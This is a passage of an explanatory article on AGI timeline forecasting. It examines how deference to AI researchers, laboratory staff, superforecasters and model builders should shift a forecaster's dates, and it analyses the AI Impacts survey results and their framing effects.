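# Deference to AI experts as a reason to lengthen or shorten AGI timelines

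## The argument from deference and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at nearly all cognitive work. Well-informed people disagree by decades about when it will arrive, and governments, funders and people choosing careers have to plan around some guess. Anyone forecasting its arrival also has to decide how far to move their forecast towards those of people who may know more. Philosophers and forecasters call this adjustment deference.

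Suppose a forecaster has worked through the evidence and thinks AGI is as likely to arrive before 2032 as after it. She then learns that surveyed AI researchers give dates in the 2040s for something similar, while some leaders of the companies that train the most capable models say 2027 or 2028. Moving towards the researchers would make her date later, and moving towards the company leaders would make it earlier. If she moves towards both, her date may stay roughly the same while she becomes less sure of it. Before adjusting her date, she needs to know what these people have forecast, because their numbers are less comparable than they look.

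### Timelines, medians and spread

A timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches some stated milestone. Most people report only the median, the date by which they give the milestone a 50% chance. The 10th percentile is the date by which they give it a 10% chance, and the span from the 10th to the 90th percentile is an 80% interval. The mode is the single most likely year, and in this field it usually falls well before the median.

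The philosopher Toby Ord gives a good example in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. Daniel Kokotajlo, an author of the scenario *AI 2027* who is well known for expecting early dates, has published a probability distribution for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Its mode is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance of reaching the milestone by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord argues that "four years" is a terrible summary of this distribution, since most listeners will hear "between three and five".

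Two forecasts can also share a median but differ widely in spread. Suppose the forecaster and a colleague both have a median of 2032, but the forecaster's 80% interval runs from 2029 to 2037 and the colleague's from 2028 to 2070. If a laboratory leader says 2028 or a researcher says 2045, the date falls within the colleague's interval but outside the forecaster's. How much each of them has to revise therefore depends on the spread, which people tend to leave out when they share their timelines.

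### Different milestones, different dates

Ord reports that a February 2026 piece in *Nature* argued that frontier AI already counts as AGI. Someone who accepts that definition has no AGI date left to forecast. Most disagreements over what counts as AGI are smaller, but they can still shift a forecast by years.

Three milestones come up often. Surveys of AI researchers define high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A separate question in the same surveys covers full automation of labour, the point at which every occupation could be fully automated. The "automated coder" is a much less demanding milestone. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group Kokotajlo belongs to, defines it as the point at which an AGI company would rather lay off all its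 human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

Comparing one forecaster's dates for different milestones shows most clearly how much the choice of milestone matters. Kokotajlo's dates below come from that update and from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gave his dates in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel. The last survey figure comes from *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers research organisation 80,000 Hours.

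| Forecaster | One milestone | A more demanding one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kokotajlo, January 2026 | Automated coder: median late 2029 | AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks: median December 2030 |
| Greenblatt | Full automation of AI research and development: about 2030 or 2031 | AI that beats all humans on the job: median about 2033 |
| Surveyed AI researchers, 2023 | HLMI: 50% chance by a date in the 2040s | All occupations automatable: 20% chance by 2079 |

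Kokotajlo has since moved his automated coder median to mid-2028. The researchers' row stands out because its date for machines that can do every job is much later than its date for machines that can do every task. A machine that can do every task would seem able to do every job, and 80,000 Hours finds it unclear why the dates are so far apart.

Adding the usual delay between two milestones to the median date for the first does not necessarily give the median date for the second. Greenblatt's two medians are two or three years apart, yet he also says that once he saw AI fully automate AI research, he would expect the later milestone probably within a year. An example shows how both can be true. Suppose there are five equally likely scenarios, in which automated research arrives in 2028, 2029, 2031, 2033 and 2038. The later milestone follows after four years in the 2029 scenario and after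 one year in the others, so it arrives in 2029, 2033, 2032, 2034 and 2039. The median is 2031 for automated research and 2033 for the later milestone. The medians are two years apart, although the median delay is one year, because the single slow scenario moves the later median from 2032 to 2033.

This matters to the forecaster because many of the early dates from laboratories are not dates for AGI. Lermen (2026) collects two of them. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, predicts a fully automated research system by 2028, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, puts a 60% chance on AI research and development with no human involvement by the end of that year. The forecaster might accept both and keep her 2032 date if she thinks the remaining step, from automated research to AGI, could well take several years. If she shares Greenblatt's view of that step, she can't comfortably do so,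 and she has a real disagreement to resolve. HLMI, by contrast, covers every task, including physical ones, so some of the gap between her 2032 and the researchers' 2040s may come from the harder milestone, though no one knows how much.

### What deference is, and what it isn't

To defer is to move one's probability towards someone else's because they hold it, independently of the reasons they give. The entry on *Epistemic deference* at the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, defines it similarly as updating on what others appear to believe, even if one ignores their reasons or finds them unpersuasive.

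Usage of "deference" varies a bit. One commenter on *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, a post on the same site, distinguishes adopting someone's probability outright from merely moving towards it. The weaker sense is more useful here, since few people with a median of 2032 will replace it with 2045. Owen Cotton-Barratt, in *Deferring* (2022), also distinguishes deferring to authority, where someone goes along with a view because a boss or a group expects it. An employee who plans around 2028 because her organisation does may not believe AGI will arrive then, though Cotton-Barratt warns that people can come to believe such working assumptions without noticing.

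People often mistake three other things for deference. One is learning an argument from an expert. Suppose a chip engineer tells the forecaster that electricity shortages will slow the growth of AI training after 2028. She checks the reasoning, finds it sound and moves her median to 2034. This isn't deference, because she would have moved just as far if she had found the argument on an unsigned sheet of paper. This test is hard to apply to oneself. Another commenter in the same discussion points out that when a speaker says AI is so many years away for certain technical reasons, listeners may think they are weighing the reasons when they are using them as an excuse to adopt the speaker's date. The arguments they hear have also been filtered, both by whether the speaker would mention counterarguments and by how the listener came to be talking to that speaker.

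Using an expert's data is also different from deferring to their timelines. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by how long they take humans, and the AI Futures Project bases its forecast of the automated coder on those measurements. Anyone who uses the data this way has to trust that METR ran its tests properly, but can ignore when METR's staff expect AGI.

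The third is adjusting a forecast because one's own model may be wrong. In April 2025 Eli Lifland, Kokotajlo's colleague, had two versions of a timelines model, which gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for a "superhuman coder", but his own median was 2030. The AI Futures Project explains that he gave some weight to the possibility that the model was flawed or missing factors, and some to other heuristics and models, which mostly gave later dates. By January 2026 he had a newer model and was adjusting in both directions. He put the automated coder about a year and a half later than the model did. He put AI at the level of top experts about a year and a half earlier, because the model left out the automation of hardware research and of the wider economy. Corrections like these don't require anyone else's opinion, but they can overlap with deference. A forecaster who widens her distribution because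 her model might be wrong, and again because experts disagree with her, may be counting the same doubt twice.

### Independent impressions and all-things-considered views

*Independent impressions*, another EA Forum post, distinguishes a person's view before deferring from their view afterward. An independent impression is what someone would believe if they did not update on the fact that others disagree. An all-things-considered view, which the post recommends acting on, also takes that disagreement into account. An independent impression can include any argument the person has heard from others and understood, but not the mere fact that those others believe the conclusion.

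The vocabulary is older than the recent interest in timelines. The EA Forum's *Independent impression* entry traces the term to the blog Overcoming Bias, where a commenter, Rolf Nelson, complained that there was no accepted term for what each person thought before factoring in everyone else's views, and Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested this one. The economist Robin Hanson liked separating people's own impressions from beliefs they borrow from others, but he saw that it could be hard to tell which is which. One person may have just looked something up in an encyclopedia, while another vaguely remembers doing so long ago, and there are many cases in between.

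A commenter who replied to Ord under the EA Forum version of *Broad Timelines* gives an example of stating both for AI. The commenter gives maybe a 25% chance that AI research and development will be fully automated in under two and a half years, and 50% in under five. A footnote says these figures are closer to the commenter's view before deference, so that other people don't defer to a view that was itself formed by deference. After deference, the distribution is a bit wider, with a correspondingly later median but also a higher chance of a very early date. Deference therefore lengthened this person's timeline as measured by the median and shortened it at the early end, and a single reported year would not show both changes.

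Few people keep the two views so separate. Lifland's median for AGI fell from 2038 to 2035 in the first half of 2024, but when he later wrote up the history for the AI Futures Project, he had forgotten exactly why. He thought it was at least partly because he had spent a lot of time around people with shorter timelines. By then he could hardly have said whether he had deferred to them or picked up their arguments, and either is possible.

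When the AI Futures Project calls a forecast "all-things-considered," it means the model's output plus whatever adjustments the forecaster thinks right, such as Lifland's corrections above. Those adjustments don't necessarily include deference to anybody.

### The argument in four premises

With these terms in place, the forecaster's reasoning, should she decide to defer, goes something like this:

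1. Some identifiable group judges this question better than I do.
2. Its forecast differs from mine in a known direction.
3. Its opinion carries information I have not already used.
4. There is a defensible way to turn that information into an adjustment.

So I should move my timeline in that direction.

Premise 1 is attractive because it holds for most questions in life. Cotton-Barratt argues that we can usually identify some person or institution who, given the facts we have, would judge better than we do. Deferring is then correct to the extent that we want accuracy above all else and are willing to do the work of finding that better judgement. The first condition can fail for a student who is trying to become a good forecaster, who may learn less by borrowing answers. The second can fail for AGI, where finding the better judge takes considerable work because each way of choosing one assumes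 a view of what good judgement is. *Why should I have opinions about AI timelines*, an essay by someone who had deferred too readily and regretted it, concludes that no way of deferring is neutral, since picking skilled forecasters favours a track record and picking laboratory leaders favours inside information.

Premise 2 depends on comparing two dates, but they may be forecasts of different events, as with the dates for automated research. If the forecaster's 2032 is for AGI and the laboratory's 2028 is for something easier, she and the laboratory may not disagree.

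Premise 3 fails when the expert's opinion rests on evidence that the person deferring has already counted. Suppose she reached 2032 using the AI Futures Project's model and then reads Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, a blog post that gives a 50% chance by 2034 of AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. The blogger says he mostly defers to the AI Futures Project on timelines, though he prefers Lifland's later numbers to Kokotajlo's, partly because he can't fully follow Kokotajlo's argument that shortages of computing power won't slow progress. His own reasoning about that argument might be new to her, but she has already counted the rest.

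Someone can accept all of this and still get stuck at premise 4. *Why should I have opinions about AI timelines* describes believing that many people were better placed to judge, but finding no way to rank them. It describes the half-joking idea of assigning a forecaster to each face of a die and planning a career around whichever date came up. A weighted average of everyone's probabilities would be less silly, but the weights would also need a justification.

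Even if all four premises hold, the argument supports neither longer nor shorter timelines until premise 2 specifies who the better judges are. If they are surveyed researchers, the forecaster should expect AGI later than 2032, but if they are laboratory leaders, and their date really is for AGI, she should expect it sooner. Ord in effect counts everybody as a judge. He thinks smart and informed people disagree too much for anyone to hold a narrow range of dates, since that would mean treating it as very unlikely that one's peers see the matter more clearly. On his version, she should mostly widen her distribution. His own is wide, with a median of 2038 and an 80% interval that runs from three years to a hundred.

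## Who counts as an expert on when AGI will arrive

The argument from deference assumes that some identifiable group can judge when AGI will arrive better than the person deferring can. Four groups have some claim to this expertise: academic AI researchers, staff at frontier laboratories (the companies that train the most capable models), superforecasters (people with records of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments), and people who build quantitative models of AI timelines.

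### What it means to treat someone as an expert

Philosophers state the idea as a condition on probabilities. Let A be the claim that AGI will arrive by 2032, and take an insider, meaning someone who works at a frontier laboratory or regularly hears unpublished information from one. The forecaster treats the insider as an expert on A if her own probability for A, given that the insider's is x, is also x:

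P(A | the insider's probability for A is x) = x

In *Local and Global Deference*, Gallow calls this local deference because it concerns one claim at a time. Under global deference, the forecaster would learn all the insider's probabilities and then adopt the insider's probability for A. Haim Gaifman showed in 1988 that the two rules are not equivalent, though Gallow's theorems imply that they differ only in cases like the one Gaifman found.

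If a forecaster would adopt whatever probability an insider gives, her present probability should equal the average of the numbers she might hear, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. If she thinks the insider is equally likely to say 90% or 50%, she should already be at 70%. If she has long treated laboratory leaders as experts and known that they give early dates, her own dates should already be early, and hearing another leader say 2028 should barely move them.

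This is a very demanding kind of trust, and it doesn't help when experts disagree. If the insider says 60% and an academic researcher says 10%, she can't match both estimates.

The philosopher Ned Hall distinguishes two reasons for treating someone as an expert. A database expert has more information than you do, while an analyst expert is better at working out what the information supports. The case for deferring to laboratory staff is mainly that they are database experts, and 80,000 Hours says company leaders have the best view of the next generation of systems. The case for deferring to superforecasters is mainly that they are analyst experts, since most of them know less about AI than researchers do.

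Hall's distinction affects which probability the forecaster should defer to. An analyst may lack information that the forecaster has, so she should adopt the probability the analyst would give after learning everything she knows. In a 2022 survey, 33 superforecasters gave a median estimate of a 25% chance of AGI by the late 2040s, under a definition that included robotics. They answered before the release of ChatGPT, so their estimate is poor evidence of what they would say today, which is what someone who admires their judgement should want to know. An insider, by contrast, may have seen results that would change anyone's mind and still infer the wrong date from them.

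### Five kinds of evidence for choosing between experts

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who contradict each other. He defines an expert as someone who has a substantial number of true beliefs about a subject, far more than most people have, and can use them to answer new questions correctly. He also allows a weaker sense, in which an expert only needs to know the evidence, the arguments and prominent researchers' opinions of them. Many AI researchers could qualify in the weaker sense. But most people who give confident dates for AGI can't be experts in the strong sense, because their dates are decades apart and so few of them can be even roughly right.

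Scientists often judge colleagues by comparing their views with their own. The forecaster can't safely do this with AGI dates. If she trusts people less the further they are from her own estimate of 2032, she will end up deferring to those who already agree with her. Goldman identifies five sources of evidence about experts that don't depend on the novice's own opinion of the disputed question.

Goldman's list begins with the experts' arguments. A novice can sometimes check an argument directly, but often only an expert can assess many of its premises. The novice may do better to watch the experts debate. If one expert answers all the evidence the other offers, and the other never does the same, that is some sign that the first knows more. Goldman warns against relying on quick, smooth replies, which skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can also produce. People who build timeline models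 do well by this standard because they publish their assumptions, which critics can then attack. Laboratory staff do worse whenever the decisive evidence is unpublished. If an insider says that internal results point to AGI in 2028, critics can't examine those results, so the novice has no debate to judge.

Agreement among other experts is useful if nearly all of them take one side and they reached their views at least partly independently. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, disputes Goldman's formal argument about independence, though he accepts that simply counting how many experts hold each view is often a bad idea. On AGI there is usually no such majority, and surveyed researchers' answers range from a few years to hundreds of years. In 2023, Samotsvety, a group of superforecasters with an unusual interest in AI, gave roughly a 28% chance of AGI by 2030. Superforecasters surveyed in 2022,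 using the same definition, gave a similar chance of AGI by a date nearly two decades later.

Forecasts from models also differ. Karnofsky's *AI Timelines* (2021) summarises several models from Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker he then helped to run. One compared the cost of training AI systems with estimates of the computation a human brain performs, and implied about a 50% chance by 2055 of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future. Another used little more than how long people had been trying to build such AI and how much they had invested in it, and gave 13% by 2060. The second model was designed to leave out most of what researchers know about AI, so the gap shows how much the result depends on the choice of method and isn't simply a disagreement between experts.

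A credential means that established members of a field think someone has mastered its methods. A doctorate in machine learning is good evidence that its holder can do machine learning research. But as 80,000 Hours points out, people can publish AI papers by specialising in one type of algorithm, without being good at thinking about trends across the whole field. Goldman cites Robyn Dawes, who found that the mental health professions had many credentials but little scientific evidence of the expertise those credentials were supposed to certify. People earn the title of superforecaster by forecasting accurately, which is unusual for a credential, but their forecasts are mostly about politics and economics over the next year or so.

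Experts' interests and biases are often the easiest thing for a novice to find out about. Goldman describes a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The difference doesn't prove that money distorted the results, since companies may choose to sponsor studies of drugs they already expect to work. Early AGI dates from AI laboratories are ambiguous in the same way, because the companies benefit from optimism and also attract people who are already optimistic. Goldman worries more about biases that an entire field shares, which a novice can't discover by consulting more of its members.

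Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise, because a novice can check an answer that she could never have worked out. His example is a solar eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130. Hardly anyone today could say whether it will happen, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it does. An astronomer who gets many such predictions right must know something that other people don't.

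The date of AGI is a bad subject for this test because by the time the forecaster can check the answer, she will no longer need an expert to tell her. One correct date also wouldn't prove much. Goldman points out that experts often pick the right answer from an enormous number of possibilities, as a doctor does in choosing among thousands of medicines, which makes luck an unlikely explanation. But people have already predicted AGI for nearly every year of the next few decades, so somebody will be right whichever of those years it arrives in. For now, the forecaster can check how well each group predicted smaller steps in AI, but she then has to decide how much that shows about their ability to predict AGI.

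The table applies Goldman's five kinds of evidence to the four groups. It draws on the strengths and weaknesses that 80,000 Hours lists for most of the groups.

| Evidence | Academic AI researchers | Laboratory staff | Superforecasters | Timeline-model builders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arguments | Surveys mostly collect dates, with few reasons | Some of the evidence is unpublished | Their reasons often rest on limited knowledge of AI | Critics can inspect the published assumptions |
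| Agreement | Dates from a few years to centuries away | Company leaders said two to five years in early 2025 | Two groups' dates for a 25% chance are about 18 years apart | Results vary widely with the method |
| Credentials | Degrees and papers in AI | Experience of building frontier models | Accuracy in tournaments | No standard credential |
| Interests and biases | Less selected for optimism than laboratory staff | Fundraising, and selection for optimism | Some groups selected for interest in AI | A public model to defend |
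| Track record | Too late on some tasks | Among the most accurate on recent progress, but too optimistic | Strong on near-term events, but the 2022 group was wrong about training compute | Short |

No group does best on every criterion. Even if track record matters most, the choice depends on which record is relevant. Superforecasters look best if skill at predicting elections carries over to AGI, and laboratory staff do if being right about the past few years of AI carries over. The groups also overlap. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project helps lead the forecasting group Samotsvety, so someone who consulted both superforecasters and model builders could easily count him twice.

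### When experience produces skill

Experience in a field makes some people better at predicting what will happen in it but only makes others more confident. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, proposes a way to tell when experience leads to skill. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors in intuitive judgement, while Klein had studied firefighters and other professionals whose intuitions often work. They expected to disagree but agreed on two conditions. The environment has to be regular enough to offer reliable cues, and the person has to have had enough practice, with good feedback, to learn them.

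Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some can tell that an infant is developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests come back positive, even if they can't at first explain how. Stock pickers are worse off, because if public information reliably predicted a stock's price, the price would already reflect it. Chance doesn't rule out skill, since poker players can learn to find good bets even though they lose many of them. But people's confidence is a poor guide to whether they have this kind of skill, so a forecaster learns little from how sure an AI lab leader sounds.

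Kahneman and Klein use long-range political forecasting as their example of a task experts do badly. Philip Tetlock's long study found that highly educated specialists predicted distant political events no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein think the specialists failed because large historical developments are too complex for anyone to forecast. When AGI arrives depends partly on technical trends that may be steadier than politics, but also on investment, regulation and whether governments go to war over chips.

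They also draw on a 1992 review by the psychologist James Shanteau, who compared professions in which experts do well with those in which they do poorly. Astronomers, chess masters, livestock judges and insurance analysts were among those who did well, while stockbrokers, clinical psychologists and intelligence analysts were among those who did poorly. Experts tended to do better when outcomes were predictable, when they had plenty of experience and good feedback, and when what they were judging stayed the same as they judged it.

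Predicting AGI has few of these advantages. AI changes quickly, and AGI arrives at most once. A researcher who predicted in 2016 that it would arrive in 2045 still doesn't know whether that was a good forecast, and she has had no earlier arrivals to practise on. In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala conclude from similar considerations that there are strong theoretical grounds to expect poor timeline predictions. They also examined a database of 95 such predictions and found that the experts contradicted one another.

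Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted result was that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this finding to mistakes in how they had built and interpreted a spreadsheet, and they agreed with her. The finding, if correct, would have been a serious problem for anyone who wanted to defer to AI researchers. The correction removes a reason to think that researchers have no special insight into timelines, but it doesn't show that they have any.

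Experts can sometimes predict an event that happens only once. AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasting, notes that experts predicted the existence of the Higgs boson and can predict astronomical events. Those predictions relied on theories that had already succeeded in many other cases. No theory of AI progress has a comparable record, so the lack of feedback on AGI itself matters more. AI Impacts also observes that the predicted dates for AI span about a century, which strongly suggests that many individual predictions are inaccurate, though the whole distribution could still be informative.

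People can also be skilled at one part of their job and unskilled at another. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and consider it normal. Auditors may be good at checking accounts receivable but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. A laboratory researcher who trains models every month gets feedback on whether a new method works and how much a larger model improves, so she may become very good at predicting what the next model will do. This is expertise about AI, but forecasting 2040 is a different task and depends on many things she can't learn from her training runs.

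Kahneman and Klein's conditions apply most directly to intuition, so a forecaster might hope to avoid them by using an explicit model. Some evidence supports this. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, with simple statistical formulas, and the formulas were more accurate in almost every case. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) also finds, from five case studies, that models do better than expert judgement. But Meehl could compare the formulas' predictions with what happened to students and patients, whereas nobody can do that for a model of AGI's arrival, and many of that model's inputs are themselves judgements.

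A model may still improve on the judgement of the person who built it. Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to diagnose patients from personality tests, then built a statistical model of how each clinician reached a diagnosis. On new cases, the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, apparently because they were more consistent. Timeline models might help similarly, for example by revealing that a forecaster has assumed fast progress for one milestone and slow progress for the next. But the benefit is probably smaller, because there is no large set of similar cases over which errors could average out.

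### A question without a field

Karnofsky argued in 2021 that no field of experts was devoted to the question of when transformative AI would arrive, and that no job or credential made anyone an expert on it. The reports he relied on required knowledge of AI, neuroscience, animal behaviour, probability, economic growth and history. He thought AI researchers had some of this knowledge, but wrote that relying on them alone would be like asking solar power developers or oil companies to forecast climate change.

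Karnofsky also doubted that the question suited an academic field. Political scientists study how governments and citizens interact, while election modellers try to predict who will win, and predicting AI seemed to him more like election modelling. Since then, small organisations such as the AI Futures Project have made timelines a main part of their work. The question now has some full-time specialists, but they are still far from the hundreds or thousands of mutually critical experts he imagined a sceptic demanding.

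Such a sceptic might say that we should ignore claims that AI will soon transform the world until a mature field exists. Karnofsky replies that waiting could use up the time in which preparation would help, and that if everyone ignored ideas without expert consensus, true ideas could never become accepted. The lack of a mature field also gives forecasters less reason to trust any predicted date, whether early or late.

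In his 2025 review for 80,000 Hours, Benjamin Todd reaches a similar view from the forecasts themselves. He says there are no experts who can tell us when to expect AGI, only "different groups of experts with different weaknesses." He still puts some weight on every group and concludes that AGI before 2030 is a realistic possibility, though many experts expect it to take much longer. He thinks it would be foolish to do nothing just because the experts disagree, and compares the situation to boarding an aeroplane that 30% of experts say will explode.

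The aeroplane example is persuasive about what to do, since even a modest chance of an explosion is a good reason to stay off the plane, but it is less useful for estimating when AGI will arrive. A passenger doesn't need to know whether the chance is 10% or 40%, but that difference might move a forecaster's median by many years. Todd mostly prefers to work from the evidence about AI.

### How much weight partial expertise deserves

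Someone who is far from a full expert can still be worth listening to. Goldman discusses a model by Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner, who give a person's opinion positive weight as long as it is better than a random device. Members of all four groups could plausibly meet this low standard on at least some questions about AI. How much the forecaster should change their estimate depends on how much more likely the person would be to hold the opinion if it were true than if it were false.

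Suppose someone gives a 50% chance that AGI will arrive by 2032, and an insider then tells her that it will. If she thinks he would say so with 90% probability if it were true and 60% if it were false, his statement is 1.5 times as likely if true, and she should move to 60%. If his job or enthusiasm would make him say it with 90% probability either way, she should stay at 50%, however much he knows about AI. A less informed academic who would say it with 80% probability if it were true, but only 20% if it were false, should move her to 80%.

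These percentages are invented, and she would struggle to estimate the real ones. But they illustrate how the same person can deserve a lot of weight on one question and very little on another. An insider who has tested an unreleased model may be far more likely to predict an automated coder next year if one is coming than if one isn't, but his prediction about AGI in 2040 may depend very little on what he has seen.

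The premise is also a comparison, so the forecaster has to apply the same tests to herself. She has never seen AGI arrive either, and she may lack both the insider's information and the superforecaster's track record. Her own date of 2032 may be partly guesswork, just as a researcher's 2045 may be, so the weaknesses of the other groups don't justify confidence in it.

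## What surveys of AI researchers say, and why they tend to lengthen timelines

Academic AI researchers have a longer written record of their expectations than any other group of experts, because AI Impacts has been sending large numbers of them nearly the same questionnaire since 2016. Their date for HLMI has moved earlier in every round but is still about a decade later than the forecaster's 2032. They give even later dates in answer to other questions in the same surveys, so she has to consider the wording of each question as closely as the dates.

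### Four rounds of the AI Impacts survey

Researchers answered the fourth and latest round in December 2024, and *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reported the results in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at six leading venues for AI research. About 10% replied, and AI Impacts analysed 1,580 responses after removing people it had invited by mistake. Taken together, the responses gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2042.

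*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the previous round, from October 2023, which 2,778 researchers answered, about 15% of those contacted. The combined forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, and full automation of labour a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116. These dates assume that science continues without serious disruption, so they are slightly too early for a forecaster who thinks a war or a long recession could interrupt AI research.

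| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

The two oldest rows are mainly of historical interest. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the 2016 round, in which authors from two machine learning conferences put HLMI 45 years away. By the end of 2024 that figure had fallen to 18 years. Most of the change came between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT appeared. AI Impacts also expanded the survey from two venues to six in that period, so the respondents came from a somewhat different population.

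Other teams have run similar surveys. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that 296 researchers asked in 2019 gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060, much the same as in 2016. An older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, from 2012 and 2013, had a median of 2040. That is close to the latest figure, but comparing the two is a poor way to tell whether researchers changed their minds over those twelve years. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that only 29 of Müller and Bostrom's 170 respondents came from a list of the 100 most cited AI authors. Others specialised in building general intelligence, and people who choose that speciality probably lean towards early dates. The AI Impacts rounds are better evidence of a trend because AI Impacts kept almost all the questions the same.

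This trend is a problem for a forecaster who wants to defer to AI researchers, because she should want to know what they think now, and the latest answers predate every model released since the end of 2024. If she expects a survey run today to give 2038, she should treat 2038 as the researchers' opinion, with some extra uncertainty because she is guessing. She can't get a precise figure by extending the trend, because the HLMI date moved two years earlier between 2016 and 2022, twelve years earlier in the next round and five in the one after that.

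### Tasks, occupations and a gap of 56 years

The HLMI question is about tasks and the full automation question is about occupations, but they seem to describe nearly the same event. For both, AI Impacts tells respondents to consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it, and to ignore work for which being human is an inherent advantage, such as serving on a jury.

Since occupations are made up of tasks, full automation should come no later than HLMI, but respondents to the 2024 survey predicted it would come 56 years later. AI Impacts assigns the two questions at random, so it is unlikely that the more cautious researchers happened to get the one about occupations. Most of the difference must come from the wording or something in the surrounding questions.

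Nobody has shown why respondents give later dates for full automation than for HLMI. The earlier questions may put a hard case in their minds. Before they date full automation, respondents estimate when machines could take over several particular jobs, including surgeon and AI researcher, and name a job they expect to be among the last to be automated. Respondents who get the HLMI question have had no such prompt, and may picture the short, well-defined tasks that AI researchers use as benchmarks. Another possibility is that the word "occupation" makes people think of employers, licences and trade unions, even though AI Impacts tells them to leave adoption out.

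If the people who dated HLMI overlooked the awkward tasks, 2042 is too early, and if the people who dated full automation were partly thinking about adoption, 2098 is too late. A forecaster can't tell from the medians which mistake is bigger. She also can't conclude that any particular researcher was inconsistent, because the two dates come from different people.

The second framing effect concerns the form of the answer. AI Impacts asks some respondents for the years by which the chance of HLMI reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. It asks others for the chance that HLMI will exist in a given number of years, such as 10, 20 and 40. Someone with a settled view would give consistent answers either way. For example, a researcher who thinks there is a 50% chance of HLMI within 40 years should answer "40 years" when asked when the chance reaches 50%, and "50%" when asked for the chance within 40 years.

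People asked for probabilities tend to give later timelines than people asked for years. A plausible reason is that many respondents have no settled view of how the probability rises over time, so they make up an answer on the spot. "Thirty years" feels like a moderate answer to when something will happen, and "20%" feels like a moderate answer to whether it will happen within thirty years, but the two answers imply very different timelines.

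AI Impacts deals with this by using both forms of the question. It fits a smooth curve to each respondent's three answers and then averages the curves. Neither form alone determines the result, but 2042 is therefore partly a compromise between the two. If AI Impacts had used only one form, the same researchers with the same opinions would have produced a different headline date.

### The same answers, combined differently

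In December 2024 Tom Adamczewski published a reanalysis of the 2023 survey, which AI Impacts lists alongside the original paper. In his version, the median expert thinks there is a 20% chance that automating all tasks or occupations will be feasible by 2048, and an 80% chance by 2103. This sounds far more cautious than "HLMI by 2047", although both come from the same responses.

Adamczewski's most important choice was to combine the answers about tasks with the answers about occupations. If the two questions describe roughly the same event, leaving either out discards evidence. He was also concerned that people had quoted the HLMI dates much more often than the later occupation dates. Combining the answers changes the result a lot. 80,000 Hours noted in its review that the occupation answers alone put the 20% point at 2079.

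He also took the median of the respondents' curves, whereas Grace and colleagues had taken the mean. Suppose three researchers give 1%, 10% and 70% for the chance of full automation by 2040. The mean is 27% and the median is 10%. A minority who expect AI very soon can raise the mean a lot, but how early their dates are has little effect on the median. At distant dates the effect can reverse, because a few researchers who doubt that full automation will ever happen can pull the mean below the median. Adamczewski considered either method reasonable and preferred the median mainly for convenience.

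His other two changes affected the presentation more than the dates. He fitted curves that pass exactly through each respondent's answers, which made little difference to the totals, and he showed how much the respondents disagreed. The middle half of them ranged from a 1% to a 60% chance for 2048, and from 25% to 100% for 2103.

Those ranges are probably the most useful part of the reanalysis for deciding how far to defer. A quarter of the researchers thought full automation by 2048 had less than a 1% chance, and another quarter thought it more likely than not. Averaging their answers gives a moderate number that few of them believe. The 100% figure is also strange, since it means that at least a quarter of the fitted curves give full automation no chance of taking longer than 80 years. Some of those respondents may have been rounding, but their answers don't look like careful forecasts.

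Adamczewski chose 2048 and 2103 because the combined curve reaches 20% and 80% in those years; no respondent answered a question about either one. He also advised against reducing the survey to a single 50% date. This advice helps the forecaster, who can see her disagreement with the survey more easily by comparing her 50% chance by 2032 with its 20% chance by 2048 than by comparing two medians.

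### A panel that answers every month

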